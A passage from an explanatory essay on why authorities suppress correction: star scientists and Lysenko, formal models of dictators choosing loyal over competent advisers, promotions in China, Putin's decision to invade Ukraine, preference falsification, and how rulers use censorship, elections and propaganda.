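The stars seem to have kept people out simply by being there. After a star's death, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% if the star had been among the more highly cited half, and by about 4%, which could be chance, if not. Fricker compares this kind of power to a traffic warden's, which affects drivers when she fines them but also when they park legally because she could. Similarly, a star may never need to reject a paper, because the people who would have written it have chosen another topic. Error correction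 then fails at the first step, since the people best placed to notice the subfield's mistakes are working on something else.

But some outsiders may have stayed away because they feared that the star's friends would reject their work, and others because they thought such a good scientist would solve the interesting problems first. Only the fear of rejection fits the idea of authority suppressing criticism. After the star's death, papers by outsiders rose by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, but did not rise where more had. This suggests that fear of rejection played some part, although Azoulay and colleagues warn that these comparisons show correlations, not causes.

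The study also does not show that science as a whole gained from the deaths. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the stars' subfields replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The stars had also done much to build the subfields the newcomers joined. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a dominant figure may help a young field by getting people to share assumptions and methods, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

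### Lysenko

Under Stalin, the Soviet government decided who was right about genetics. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and held that plants could pass on characteristics they acquired from their surroundings. He promised quick improvements in harvests, which geneticists could not honestly promise, and won Stalin's support in the 1930s. In 1940 the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and a critic of Lysenko. Vavilov died in prison in 1943.

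The dispute officially ended in August 1948, at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy. Lysenko attacked genetics in a speech that Stalin had edited, and several scientists argued against him. On the last day, Lysenko told the meeting that the Communist Party's Central Committee had read and approved his speech. Some of his opponents promptly recanted, though they had heard no new evidence about heredity. Universities then dismissed geneticists and dropped the subject from their courses, and laboratories destroyed their stocks of fruit flies.

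Lysenko's supporters dismissed genetics as foreign and bourgeois, a prejudice about who its proponents were, and treated his own peasant background as a point in his favour. Soviet newspapers had celebrated him as a "barefoot professor" who learned from the soil while academics studied flies. A speaker's humble origins are no better evidence for his theory than a professor's title. Practical farmers often know things that academics miss, and a reader of Fricker might have sympathised with Lysenko for that reason, but someone still had to test his claims by growing the wheat beside a control plot and comparing the harvests.

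Lysenko kept his hold on Soviet biology after Stalin died in 1953, and Nikita Khrushchev came to support him too. Lysenko lost that hold only after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. The Academy of Sciences then sent a commission to examine the records of his experimental farm, and it published a damning report.

### Filtering ideas and protecting leaders

Every field has to reject most challenges to its accepted theories, because most of those challenges are wrong. Suppose outsiders send a journal 100 papers disputing an accepted theory, of which five are right. Good referees accept four of those five and reject 90 of the other 95, so only one of the 91 rejected papers is right. The journal still looks closed to dissent from the outside, and whoever wrote that paper will probably say that it is. The rejection rate alone can't show whether that complaint is justified.

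A more informative question is whether the verdict depends on whose work the paper threatens. Referees who reject a paper that challenges the field's leader are protecting her if they would have accepted the same methods and data in her support, but if they would have rejected them either way, they are screening for quality, perhaps too strictly. Researchers can test this by sending referees papers that differ only in their conclusions, or by checking whether the leader's own papers meet the standard imposed on her critics.

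The growth in papers after star scientists died was greatest among those that other scientists later cited most, which is not what one would expect if the stars' presence had mainly kept out bad ideas. Citations measure attention rather than truth, and nobody knows how many weak papers the stars' reputations also prevented. Still, their presence seems to have kept out a good deal of valuable work, even though few of them were in a position to reject anyone.

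The barrier was also low. An American biologist who avoided a star's subfield, or whose paper the star's friends turned down, could try another journal or topic, and some outsiders published in the subfield while the star was alive. A Soviet geneticist in 1949 had no other university or journal in the country to try, because the same party controlled them all. Evidence against Lysenko kept accumulating in countries his patrons did not govern, including Britain, where James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953.

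## Why insecure rulers prefer loyal advisers to competent ones

Rulers' closest advisers are dangerous to them because they know the government's weak points and could help a rival exploit them. The geneticists who could have told Stalin that Lysenko was wrong about wheat were less of a threat, because they had no way of removing him from power. When choosing advisers, rulers therefore face a loyalty–competence trade-off, a choice between able people who could betray them and weaker ones who are safer. Rulers who choose the weaker ones may miss bad news because nobody around them can recognise it.

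### The dangerous vizier

The economists Egorov and Sonin (2011) modelled the choice between loyal and competent advisers in *Dictators and their Viziers*. Viziers were the chief ministers of Ottoman sultans and other Muslim rulers, but in the model a vizier can be any close adviser to a dictator.

Suppose a rival plotting against the ruler offers the vizier a reward for his help. If the vizier joins and the plot fails, the ruler will punish him, perhaps with death, so a vizier who can't tell a strong plot from a weak one will usually refuse. An able vizier can warn the ruler of serious threats, but he can use the same skill to wait for a plot he knows will succeed and join it.

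In this model, the mediocre vizier may be just as greedy as the able one, but he stays loyal because he isn't sure who will win.

Threats and promises do little to secure an adviser's loyalty, because the ruler can keep them only if she survives. A vizier who knows the ruler is about to fall has no reason to fear her executioner or to value the pension she has offered him. Egorov and Sonin concluded that rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones, hire mediocre but loyal people over competent ones.

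*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) explains the same preference differently. In its model, a subordinate chooses how hard to work to keep the ruler in power. An able subordinate has better prospects than a less able one if the ruler falls, so he does less to keep her in power.

These models are simple by design. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists who developed the vizier model called it a "toy model", meaning one that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

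### What an adviser's loyalty costs

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) sets out a version that is easy to work through with numbers. In each period, the ruler is vulnerable with probability q. She can take a costly precaution, such as calling loyal troops into the capital, which guarantees she survives. If she is vulnerable and doesn't take it, she falls. She can't tell whether she is vulnerable, so she relies on an adviser.

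The adviser's competence, θ, lies between 0 and 1. He always sees an alarm when the ruler is vulnerable. When she is safe, he recognises this with probability θ, and otherwise he sees a false alarm. After an alarm, the probability that the threat is real is therefore

P = q / [q + (1 − θ)(1 − q)]

If he passes on the alarm, the ruler survives and pays him a wage w. He can also hide it and tell her that she is safe. If the threat is real, she then falls and her rival gives him a reward R. If the alarm was false, she survives, finds out that he lied and imposes a punishment that costs him π. He gains by lying if PR − (1 − P)π is greater than w, which works out as

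R > w + (1 − θ)(1 − q)(w + π) / q

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. A perfect adviser (θ = 1) never sees a false alarm, so he knows the threat is real whenever he sees an alarm, and he will then betray the ruler for any reward above 1. An adviser of competence 0.5 sees false alarms in 40% of periods. When he sees an alarm, the threat has only a one-in-three chance of being real, so he will betray her only for a reward above 11.

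Harsher punishment widens this gap. If the ruler raises the punishment from 4 to 400, the mediocre adviser's price rises from 11 to 803. The perfect adviser's price stays at 1, because he betrays her only when he knows she won't be there to punish him.

The mediocre adviser also has a drawback, since the ruler keeps taking precautions against threats that don't exist. Suppose rivals' offers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5, so small offers are more common than large ones. With the perfect adviser, the ruler falls in about 16% of periods and takes precautions in about 4%. With the mediocre one, she falls in about 2% and takes precautions in about 53%.

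The ruler's best choice of adviser depends on how much losing power would hurt her. If it would hurt her three times as much as taking a precaution, the perfect adviser is the better choice. If it would hurt her ten times as much, the mediocre one is much better. A ruler who could pick any level of competence would choose about 0.8 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second.

With the perfect adviser, correction usually fails at the reporting step, because he sees the threat and conceals it. The mediocre adviser notices less but reports more honestly. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026, a revision of the 2023 paper of the same title) assumes that weak advisers also miss some real threats. Mediocrity then protects the ruler less than in this example, but a ruler with more to lose still chooses less able advisers.

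### How repression makes advice worse

The 2023 model also explains why some rulers have more to lose than others. After each struggle for power, the winner decides whether to repress the loser. Repression makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it also gives the winner a lasting reputation for repression. Anyone who later overthrows her will expect her to repress him if she returns to power, so he has a strong reason to get rid of her for good.

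Losing power would now be worse for her, as in the example when the loss rose from three precautions to ten. So she chooses less able advisers and makes more mistakes as a result. She also has less reason to hold back next time, because she already has the reputation. Egorov and Sonin call such a regime a "degenerate autocracy". Nobody in it needs to be vain or irrational, since each decision makes sense for a ruler who wants to survive.

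Not all autocracies follow this pattern. If rulers expect their successors to spare them, they have a reason to spare the people they defeat. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, 17 of the 54 leaders held the post more than once. In the model, rulers in these more lenient regimes choose advisers at least as able as those chosen in repressive ones. But if everyone expects repression whatever they do, everyone represses, so two countries in the same circumstances can end up with very different governments.

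The theory implies that dictators may start out with brilliant advisers and replace them as their own fear of leaving office grows. As evidence of late decline, Egorov and Sonin cite work by Jones and Olken, who used leaders' unexpected deaths to measure how much individual leaders affect economic growth. The harmful effects were strongest among unconstrained autocrats. This supports the view that such rulers do damage, but it doesn't show that their advisers had become less able.

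### Franco's technocrats

Francisco Franco had ruled Spain for nearly two decades when he appointed technocrats whose reforms of 1957–59 laid the foundations of the country's "economic miracle". The theory suggests that he should have been surrounding himself with mediocrities by then, and in 2023 Egorov and Sonin mentioned him as an exception. In the revised paper, they argue instead that he fits their model, because repression in Spain had already fallen drastically.

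This defence fits their model badly, because in it a ruler who has repressed opponents can never lose that reputation. Franco's regime had executed tens of thousands of people, so if he had fallen in 1957, his enemies would still have had ample reason to punish him.

In the 2023 version, a ruler also hires abler people when she is less likely to be vulnerable. This result explains Franco's case better, because he had few serious rivals left by 1957. Economists may also be safer to hire than generals, because someone can know how to bring down inflation without knowing whether a coup would succeed. A dictator might therefore hire for ability in the finance ministry while still hiring for loyalty in the secret police.

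### Who gets promoted in China

Nobody can directly observe how well an adviser would judge a plot, so researchers have studied whom rulers promote, especially in China, where career histories show which officials have worked together.

Bai and Zhou's *Mao's last revolution* uses biographies of members of the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1945 to 1982. An earlier version of the paper reports that mediocre members often replaced competent ones during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. It attributes this to the higher stakes for Mao, which made able colleagues look more like challengers than helpers. The pattern fits the theory, but a purge on that scale also removed people for their ideology or because of local feuds, and it would probably have lowered the general level of ability even if Mao had never weighed competence against loyalty.

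Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, studied more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese army, treating personal ties to the leader as a sign of loyalty and combat experience as a sign of competence. Leaders generally wanted both, but they favoured officers with personal ties when they faced threats at home and experienced officers when the threats came from abroad. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, repeated the analysis with the same data and confirmed the main results.

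This is a better test because the same party chose officers for the same army, and its choices changed with the threat it faced. A leader most needs competent generals when fighting a foreign army, but they are also the most dangerous to him if he fears a coup.

Personal ties are an uncertain sign of loyalty. In the Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, Mattingly examined over 12,000 top military appointments. Under Hu Jintao, officers who had worked with one of the generals on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the army, were much more likely to win promotion. Corruption cases later revealed that officers had systematically paid their patrons. The ties may therefore have reflected bribery more than loyalty to Hu. They mattered much less for promotion under his successor, Xi Jinping.

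A ruler who removes powerful people doesn't always replace them with loyal but less competent ones. Xi has also purged many senior officers. According to an article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, the purges give him a chance to promote younger officers who are better educated and have more experience of real operations.

### When loyal people are also able

Ties to a ruler can even help able people rise. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014), in *Political Selection in China*, studied China's provincial party secretaries and governors from 1993 to 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he had worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of top party leaders who decide on promotions. They measured performance by the province's economic growth.

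About 7% of provincial leaders won promotion in an average year. An increase of one standard deviation in provincial growth raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for unconnected ones. Leaders whose provinces grew slowly had little chance of promotion, whatever their connections.

One explanation is that party leaders could safely promote able people they already trusted. Another is that leaders knew more about a connected official's province and could better judge his ability from its growth figures. If the second explanation were right, the advantage should have shrunk as officials stayed longer in their posts and everyone else had more years of growth to judge them by. Jia and colleagues found no sign of this. They found, however, that growth and connections reinforced each other more strongly when the official was much younger than his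 patron, and so more likely to be a follower than a rival.

Findings differ on how much performance matters for promotion. *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?* summarises work by Landry, Lü and Duan, who found that good performance helped officials win promotion in counties but not in provinces or in the prefectures between them. This fits the trade-off, since the head of a county poses little threat to the national leadership. It could also fit the results of Jia and colleagues, because if growth helps only connected officials win promotion, the effect may not show up in an average over all officials. But the same summary mentions Zuo's study of city mayors, which found that neither performance nor connections had an effect on promotion.

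Rulers have other ways to make able subordinates safer. In their 2026 paper, Egorov and Sonin show that a ruler with two advisers can choose more competent people than a ruler with one. Each adviser needs a larger reward to risk a betrayal because the other might warn the ruler. They also describe a model by McMahon and Slantchev in which the ruler appoints the most competent general and keeps him short of money. If an adviser could not defect at all, as might be true of an AI system, the ruler would not have to choose between loyalty and competence.

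The ruler's own ability may also matter. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a theory in which the adviser may try to seize power for himself. Rulers too incompetent to be confident of winning such a contest do without a right-hand man. Idi Amin had none in Uganda and often served as his own defence minister. Most dictators choose someone of middling ability, such as Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can risk appointing a very able deputy. Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, relied for most of his rule on İsmet İnönü, a brilliant diplomat and strategist who later succeeded him as president. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, and Gehlbach regards partnerships like Atatürk's as exceptional.

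### The decision to invade Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin's later papers take their title from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In the 2026 version, they describe the decision to invade as the result of a botched process for handling intelligence at the top of the Russian state. Vladimir Putin had come to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and had given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, the decision depended on a few people close to him who "acted like yes-men".

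In *Loyal but Powerless*, Prokopenko (2026) offers a different explanation. She interviewed several dozen people in the federal bureaucracy, state companies and big private businesses, some before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and some after it. In her account, Russia's civilian officials and business leaders understood why the war made no economic sense. Hundreds of billions in reserves lay in Western countries that could seize them, and Russian industry depended on imported technology that sanctions would cut off. They did not argue against the invasion, because by then they had no room to do so.

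On this view, Putin had taught his subordinates over two decades to keep out of politics. In 2007 Viktor Cherkesov, an old ally who ran the drug control service, published an article criticising feuds between the security services. Putin removed him the following year. Others learned from his removal that even a close friend of the president could not air disagreements in public. A manager in the state sector told Prokopenko that people who complain that a task is impossible soon lose their jobs.

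The two explanations imply different remedies. Better advisers would have helped Putin if the ones he had were incompetent, but if they were able and kept silent, more talented replacements might have kept silent too. Russian officials' handling of the economic shock of 2022 suggests that many of them were very good at their jobs.

But Prokopenko studied mainly civilian technocrats, who could know what sanctions would cost without knowing how hard Ukraine would fight. The economic officials may have been competent but silent, while the people who assessed Ukraine were wrong. After the war had gone badly, some interviewees may also have exaggerated how much they understood beforehand.

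The invasion also fits the formal model less closely than the title suggests. In the model, the adviser deceives the ruler to help a rival take power. Egorov and Sonin accept that treason did not cause this disaster, and blame Putin's inner circle for failing to warn him of the likely consequences. They suggest that when a ruler chooses weak advisers to protect herself, she gets poor advice on other subjects too. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

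They also write that Putin ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported his plan. The ruler in the model always follows her adviser's recommendation, so the model leaves out the third step of correction, where a ruler fails if she hears a competent warning and dismisses it.

Egorov and Sonin compare Putin's decision to invade Ukraine with Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's seizure of the Falkland Islands. They chose these cases because the decisions ended badly. Showing that degenerate autocracies make worse decisions would also require counting dictators' successful gambles and the disasters that elected governments began. They discuss the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which rested partly on a dramatic underestimate of later costs, but treat it as different because it never threatened stability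 within the United States. They also acknowledge that people could find reasons for each dictator's decision at the time. The Argentine generals, for example, had some grounds to expect a muted British response.

### Leaders who can survive losing

Elected leaders usually have much less to lose than dictators. A defeated prime minister can write her memoirs or return to parliament, so she risks less by appointing ministers who are able enough to replace her. An early version of Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* gives a related reason why democracies tend to have more talented people in government. A dictator would often benefit from promising failed plotters a punishment milder than death, but nobody can hold him to that promise.

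Elected leaders may still prefer loyal advisers, because able ones often want different policies. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader whose power is not under threat. She can consult an adviser who shares her aims but knows less, one who knows more but has different aims, or both.

Suppose the better-informed adviser wants the leader to spend £3 million more on a project than she would choose if she knew the facts. If a false report would raise her spending by £10 million, he tells the truth, because overshooting his target by £7 million is worse for him than falling £3 million short. If she also consults a loyal adviser, each report affects her decision less. A lie might now raise spending by only £5 million. He prefers that £2 million overshoot to the £3 million shortfall, so he lies.

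A leader may therefore do better not to consult the loyal adviser. Migrow and colleagues find that she should consult both advisers when their aims are close to hers. As the expert's aims move further from hers, she should first stop consulting the loyal adviser, to keep the expert honest. When the expert's aims differ so much that he would not be honest even if consulted alone, she should rely on the loyal adviser instead.

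Evidence from the United States suggests that presidents face a choice between loyalty and competence. Migrow and colleagues cite work by Parsneau, who found that presidents put loyalty ahead of experience when they filled posts just below cabinet level in the departments they cared about most. Krause and O'Connell found that loyalty tends to crowd out policy expertise in the highest appointments. Presidents can favour loyalty without fearing a coup, since voters elect them to carry out a programme and they have good reason to want officials who will do so. Some presidents have also appointed people who disagreed with them, as George W. Bush did with Colin Powell, who opposed the Iraq War.

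Managers of firms can usually survive losing their jobs too, so the vizier model should apply only weakly to most of them. The retail manager might hire a gifted deputy even if the board could one day prefer him, because she could find another job. But if she has told the board in writing that the trial of the new stock software went well, a deputy who can read the test results could end her career, so she has a reason to hire someone who can't. A founder who would go to prison if anyone understood the accounts has an even stronger reason to avoid a talented finance director. These examples are inferred from the model and are not findings about firms.

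A firm can also reward a deputy for betraying his manager. If the deputy takes the test results to the board, he has betrayed the manager but served the company, and the board can protect him or give him her job. A dictator's adviser has no board to go to, and the dictator can treat it as treason if he shows anyone else that she is wrong.

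## Why repression hides public opinion from the ruler

A ruler who distrusts her advisers could ask the public instead, but citizens also have reasons to hide the truth. If the police arrest people who complain, most people will say they are content, and the ruler can't tell whether the cheering she hears is sincere. Correction fails at the reporting step, as it did among Nokia's middle managers, but on the scale of a whole country.

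### Public support and private dislike

Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term, and *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and sixteen months later he fled the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put it down. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

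In Kuran's model, each citizen publicly backs either the government or the opposition. Her private preference, x, runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and she expects a share S of the public to back the opposition. Her payoffs are

Backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

f and F are her gains from being known to support each side, such as safety or comradeship, and both grow with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of being true to herself. The model leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one person's stance hardly affects whether it falls.

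If f, F and N each equal the number in their brackets, she switches to the opposition once S exceeds 1 − x. Someone with x = 0.9 speaks out when she expects more than 10% of people to do so, while someone with x = 0.6 waits until she expects more than 40%. In a country where everybody's x is 0.9, everybody detests the government, but nobody will say so as long as they all expect the others to stay quiet. Discontent alone is therefore not enough to start a revolution. Kuran cites a study by Snyder and Tilly that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

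### How support can vanish in a day

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already shown how much can depend on one person. He imagined 100 people milling around in a square. One will riot alone, another will join once he sees one rioter, another once he sees two, and so on up to a person who waits for 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, only the first person riots.

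The same arithmetic can make a dictatorship look stable. Suppose that 100 people are in a square and none will protest alone. Two of them will protest if one other person does, and each of the other 98 needs one more protester than the last, from two up to 99. Nobody protests. Then the police kill the brother of one of the first two, and he stops caring about the risk. He protests alone, the second person joins him, and the remaining 98 follow. The average person's willingness to protest has hardly changed, so even a poll that everyone answered honestly the day before would not have predicted the protest.

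A revolution can also exaggerate how much people hated the old government. In Kuran's model, someone with x = 0.3 prefers the government but joins the opposition once it has more than 70% of the public. The new rulers then can't tell who sincerely supports them. Kuran suggests that new rulers often turn to repression, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution, because they remember how fast the old government's support disappeared.

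The theory is better at explaining why a revolution comes as a surprise than at predicting one. Nobody can observe in advance how many people must protest before each citizen will join them, and a contented population looks the same from outside as a frightened one.

### Ceaușescu's last speech

Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist regime in Romania collapsed within about a week. Ivanes, in *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, dates the beginning to 15 December 1989, when the secret police moved to evict László Tőkés, an ethnic Hungarian pastor, from his home in Timișoara. Supporters gathered round the house. Troops fired on the crowds that formed over the next few days, but by 20 December the demonstrators controlled the city. The Romanian media reported nothing, and people elsewhere heard the news from Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station.

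On 21 December, Ceaușescu addressed a mass meeting in Palace Square in Bucharest to condemn the unrest. Tens of thousands had cheered him there in 1968, when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but this time the crowd jeered. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points to the shock visible on his face in video of the speech. The army changed sides the next morning, Ceaușescu fled, and soldiers shot him and his wife on Christmas Day.

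Kuran's theory fits these events well, but they had other causes too. Ivanes describes a group of middle-ranking officials, retired generals and secret police officers who had been plotting against Ceaușescu for some time and took power once the crowds had brought him down. Romanians had also just watched revolutions succeed in neighbouring countries, and had good reason to think the Soviet Union would not rescue Ceaușescu. He knew of some opposition, since he had personally ordered the attack on the crowds in Timișoara, but he seems to have misjudged how many people in the capital agreed with them.

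### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that repression makes people hide their real views, so the ruler can't tell how much support he has. He called this the dictator's dilemma, and concluded that the more powerful a dictator is, the more reason he has to be afraid. Some writers use the name for a different problem. For example, *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) applies it to advisers who feed a dictator increasingly false reports.

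Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to test Wintrobe's conclusion. A ruler is popular with probability p. People always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability q, which rises with repression. The chance that a ruler who hears cheering is really popular is therefore

P = p / [p + (1 − p)q]

A ruler can call out her security forces, which keeps her in power but is costly. If she doesn't, the opposition can challenge her, and it wins if she is unpopular. Repression makes public cheering a less reliable sign of her popularity, but it also makes calling out the forces cheaper because they are already organised and paid.

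Suppose p is 30% and the opposition will challenge the ruler only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40%. The table shows what happens under three levels of repression when the crowds cheer, with the value of staying in office set to 1.

| | Mild | Moderate | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler (q) | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the cheered ruler is popular (P) | 68% | 42% | 32% |
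| Cost of calling out the forces | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Would the opposition challenge her if she doesn't? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her best choice | Do nothing | Do nothing and hope | Call out the forces |

Under mild repression, there is still a 32% chance that the ruler is unpopular, and neither she nor the opposition knows whether she is. The opposition finds the cheering convincing enough to stay at home, so she is safe and faces no dilemma. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that the dilemma depends largely on what the opposition believes, not only on what the ruler believes.

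Under moderate repression, the opposition doubts that the cheering is sincere. The ruler can give up 0.7 for protection she may not need or accept a 42% chance of survival without it, and she takes the gamble. Under harsh repression, little can be inferred from the cheering, and she still may not need protection, but she chooses it because she has to give up only 0.2. She can "afford not to learn", in Deutsch's phrase, because she survives every time without finding out what people think.

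Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds only to the extent that the security forces obey, which the model assumes they always do. But Romanian troops fired on demonstrators in Bucharest and then joined them the next morning. Soldiers may hide their views for the same reasons as everyone else, so a ruler who relies on force still has to guess what they think.

### Elections that a ruler can lose

A ruler can ease the dilemma by holding an election that she controls but might lose. Suppose the moderately repressive ruler in the table arranges one that she always wins if she is popular. If she is unpopular, she steals it 48% of the time and otherwise loses. When she wins, the opposition puts the chance that she is popular at 60%, which is just enough to deter it. Her overall chance of survival rises from 42% to 69%.

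If a ruler stole every election, winning would persuade nobody. Voters in Communist Romania could choose only candidates from an approved list, so Ceaușescu could learn nothing from the elections and their results could not have deterred anyone. A ruler who holds an informative election risks losing power. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both had to step down after votes that went against them.

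Managed elections are a crude way for a ruler to learn about public opinion. If she loses, she learns the truth too late to use it, and if she wins, her estimate of the chance that she is popular rises only from 42% to 60%. Gehlbach and colleagues also found that, when building a repressive state is neither very easy nor very hard, a ruler who can hold managed elections may choose more repression than one who can't, because the elections make up for some of the credibility that repression destroys.

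### Polls and petitions

Rulers can also commission polls, but people who fear the police may not trust a pollster's promise of anonymity. Researchers can work around this problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents a list of three politicians and ask how many they support, without asking which. The other half see the same list with the ruler added. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.9, about 70% of people support the ruler, though nobody has had to say whether they do.

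Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. When they repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022, their estimates were 10 to 20 points below ordinary polls, but their checks suggested that the method was now underestimating support. Polls in a repressive country can therefore be roughly right. They still don't show how many people would join a protest if others went first, and Granovetter's two crowds could have given a pollster almost identical answers.

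People are less afraid to petition than to criticise, because a petition is a request for help. A citizen who would never criticise the leader may write to the party about a leaking roof or a corrupt housing official, and will give names and dates. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who studied the archives of communist Bulgaria, argues that its leaders valued complaints as a measure of public opinion, and that people complained only while they expected a response. A fall in complaints could therefore be a worse sign than a rise, because it could mean that people no longer expected the authorities to help.

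Petitions have to pass through officials who may be the subject of the complaint. In China, higher authorities for years judged local governments partly by how many petitioners took their complaints to a higher level. Some local officials responded by intercepting people on their way to Beijing and detaining them. The ruler gets useful information from petitions about problems such as leaking roofs, but much less about the officials who handle the petitions.

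### What a free press costs a ruler

Local officials who take bribes or falsify harvest figures won't report themselves. A ruler can send the secret service to watch them, but its agents may take a share of the bribes. In *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin model the ruler's choice between the secret service and free media. Free media collect information from many people, which keeps officials more honest, but they may help citizens coordinate against the ruler.

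Suppose that a free press would keep officials honest, raising a ruler's tax income from 15 to 20, but would cut her chance of staying in power from 95% to 90%. If taxes are her only income, her expected income is 0.90 × 20 = 18 with a free press and 0.95 × 15 = 14.25 without one, so she allows a free press. If she also receives 100 from oil, her expected income is 0.90 × 120 = 108 with a free press and 0.95 × 115 = 109.25 without one, so she censors. With oil, she would lose much more income if she lost power, but honest officials would still add only 5.

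Egorov, Guriev and Sonin predicted less media freedom in countries rich in natural resources, and found this pattern both when comparing countries and when following the same countries over time. The pattern may also have other causes, since oil money pays for police and for handouts that keep people content.

A ruler can allow a partly free press. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argued in 2014 that the Chinese government lets journalists investigate low-ranking officials, but adjusts the number of reports it permits according to the level of social tension. When a report exposes a corrupt mayor, the government can dismiss him, but readers can't tell whether the other mayors are honest or censors have blocked the stories about them. In an extension of Lorentzen's model, the government may restrict newspapers further when information it can't control, such as online gossip, spreads.

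### What Chinese censors delete

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tested what Chinese censors remove from social media. They downloaded millions of posts from 2011 before the censors could reach them, then checked later which had been removed. Posts that harshly criticised the government, its leaders and its policies were no more likely to be removed than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that could bring crowds onto the streets, and deleted them even when they supported the government.

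This fits the trade-off well, because leaders can learn from criticism which officials and policies people dislike, while other citizens can learn from talk of a demonstration that they would not be protesting alone. Chinese censorship in 2011 therefore seems to have done more to prevent people from acting together than to keep complaints from reaching leaders.

The study covers only what people were willing to post, so anyone who reads the surviving posts, or trains an AI model on them, misses the criticism people kept to themselves. Professional journalists had further reasons for caution. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) describe how Chinese media owners, editors and reporters earned advertising contracts, good jobs and bonuses by avoiding dangerous subjects. They also note that censorship increased as China's economic growth slowed, so the tolerance of 2011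 may not have lasted.

### Rulers who would rather be popular

In Kuran's model, people know they dislike the government but hide it. Guriev and Treisman study rulers who try to prevent the dislike from forming. In what they call an informational autocracy, the leader survives mainly by convincing people he is competent, and uses violence sparingly. Such leaders hold elections, harass opponents or charge them with invented non-political crimes, and often conceal their part in any killings. Guriev and Treisman's examples include Alberto Fujimori's Peru, whose intelligence chief paid million-dollar bribes to television stations, and Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore. Writing in 2016, they also included Vladimir Putin's Russia, which has since become far more openly repressive.

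In their model, a small elite knows whether the ruler is competent. Everyone else judges from their living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite publishes. The ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying the elite's silence or police, but that money comes out of public services and people's incomes. If he spends too much on looking competent, people notice that they are getting poorer.

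Propaganda can work even on people who know that the ruler has a reason to lie. Suppose that half of all rulers are competent and can always produce convincing evidence of it. Incompetent rulers have to fake the evidence, and succeed in 60% of years. A citizen who sees a convincing display should then put the chance that her ruler is competent at 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 63%. After three convincing years in a row, she should put it at 82%. An incompetent ruler who survives his early years can therefore build a good reputation even among people who reason correctly.

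When propaganda works, most citizens never notice that their leader is incompetent, so correction fails at the first step. A secret ballot would expose falsified support, but citizens who sincerely support an incompetent leader would still vote for him. Even if the ruler commissioned accurate polls, he would learn only how well his propaganda is working.

In this model, rulers use force only as a last resort, because people who see it learn that the cheaper methods have failed. The model also predicts that rulers will spend relatively more on propaganda and censorship in bad times. Guriev and Treisman cite Turkey, where growth fell from 7.8% in 2010 to 0.8% in 2012 and the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49. A single country can't establish the link, and jailing journalists is also a kind of repression. The model is less able to explain why rulers of similar countries choose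 different methods. It allows for some rulers who censor the elite and others who buy its support, as Morocco's kings have tended to do, but it doesn't predict which kind a given country will have.

### When a ruler's backers know too much about him

Gilli and Li (2021), in *Selectorate’s information and dictator’s accountability*, show that exposing a ruler's incompetence can make the ruler behave worse, even when the ruler survives by hiding it. In their model, the people who learn the truth are the powerful supporters, such as generals, whom every dictator needs.

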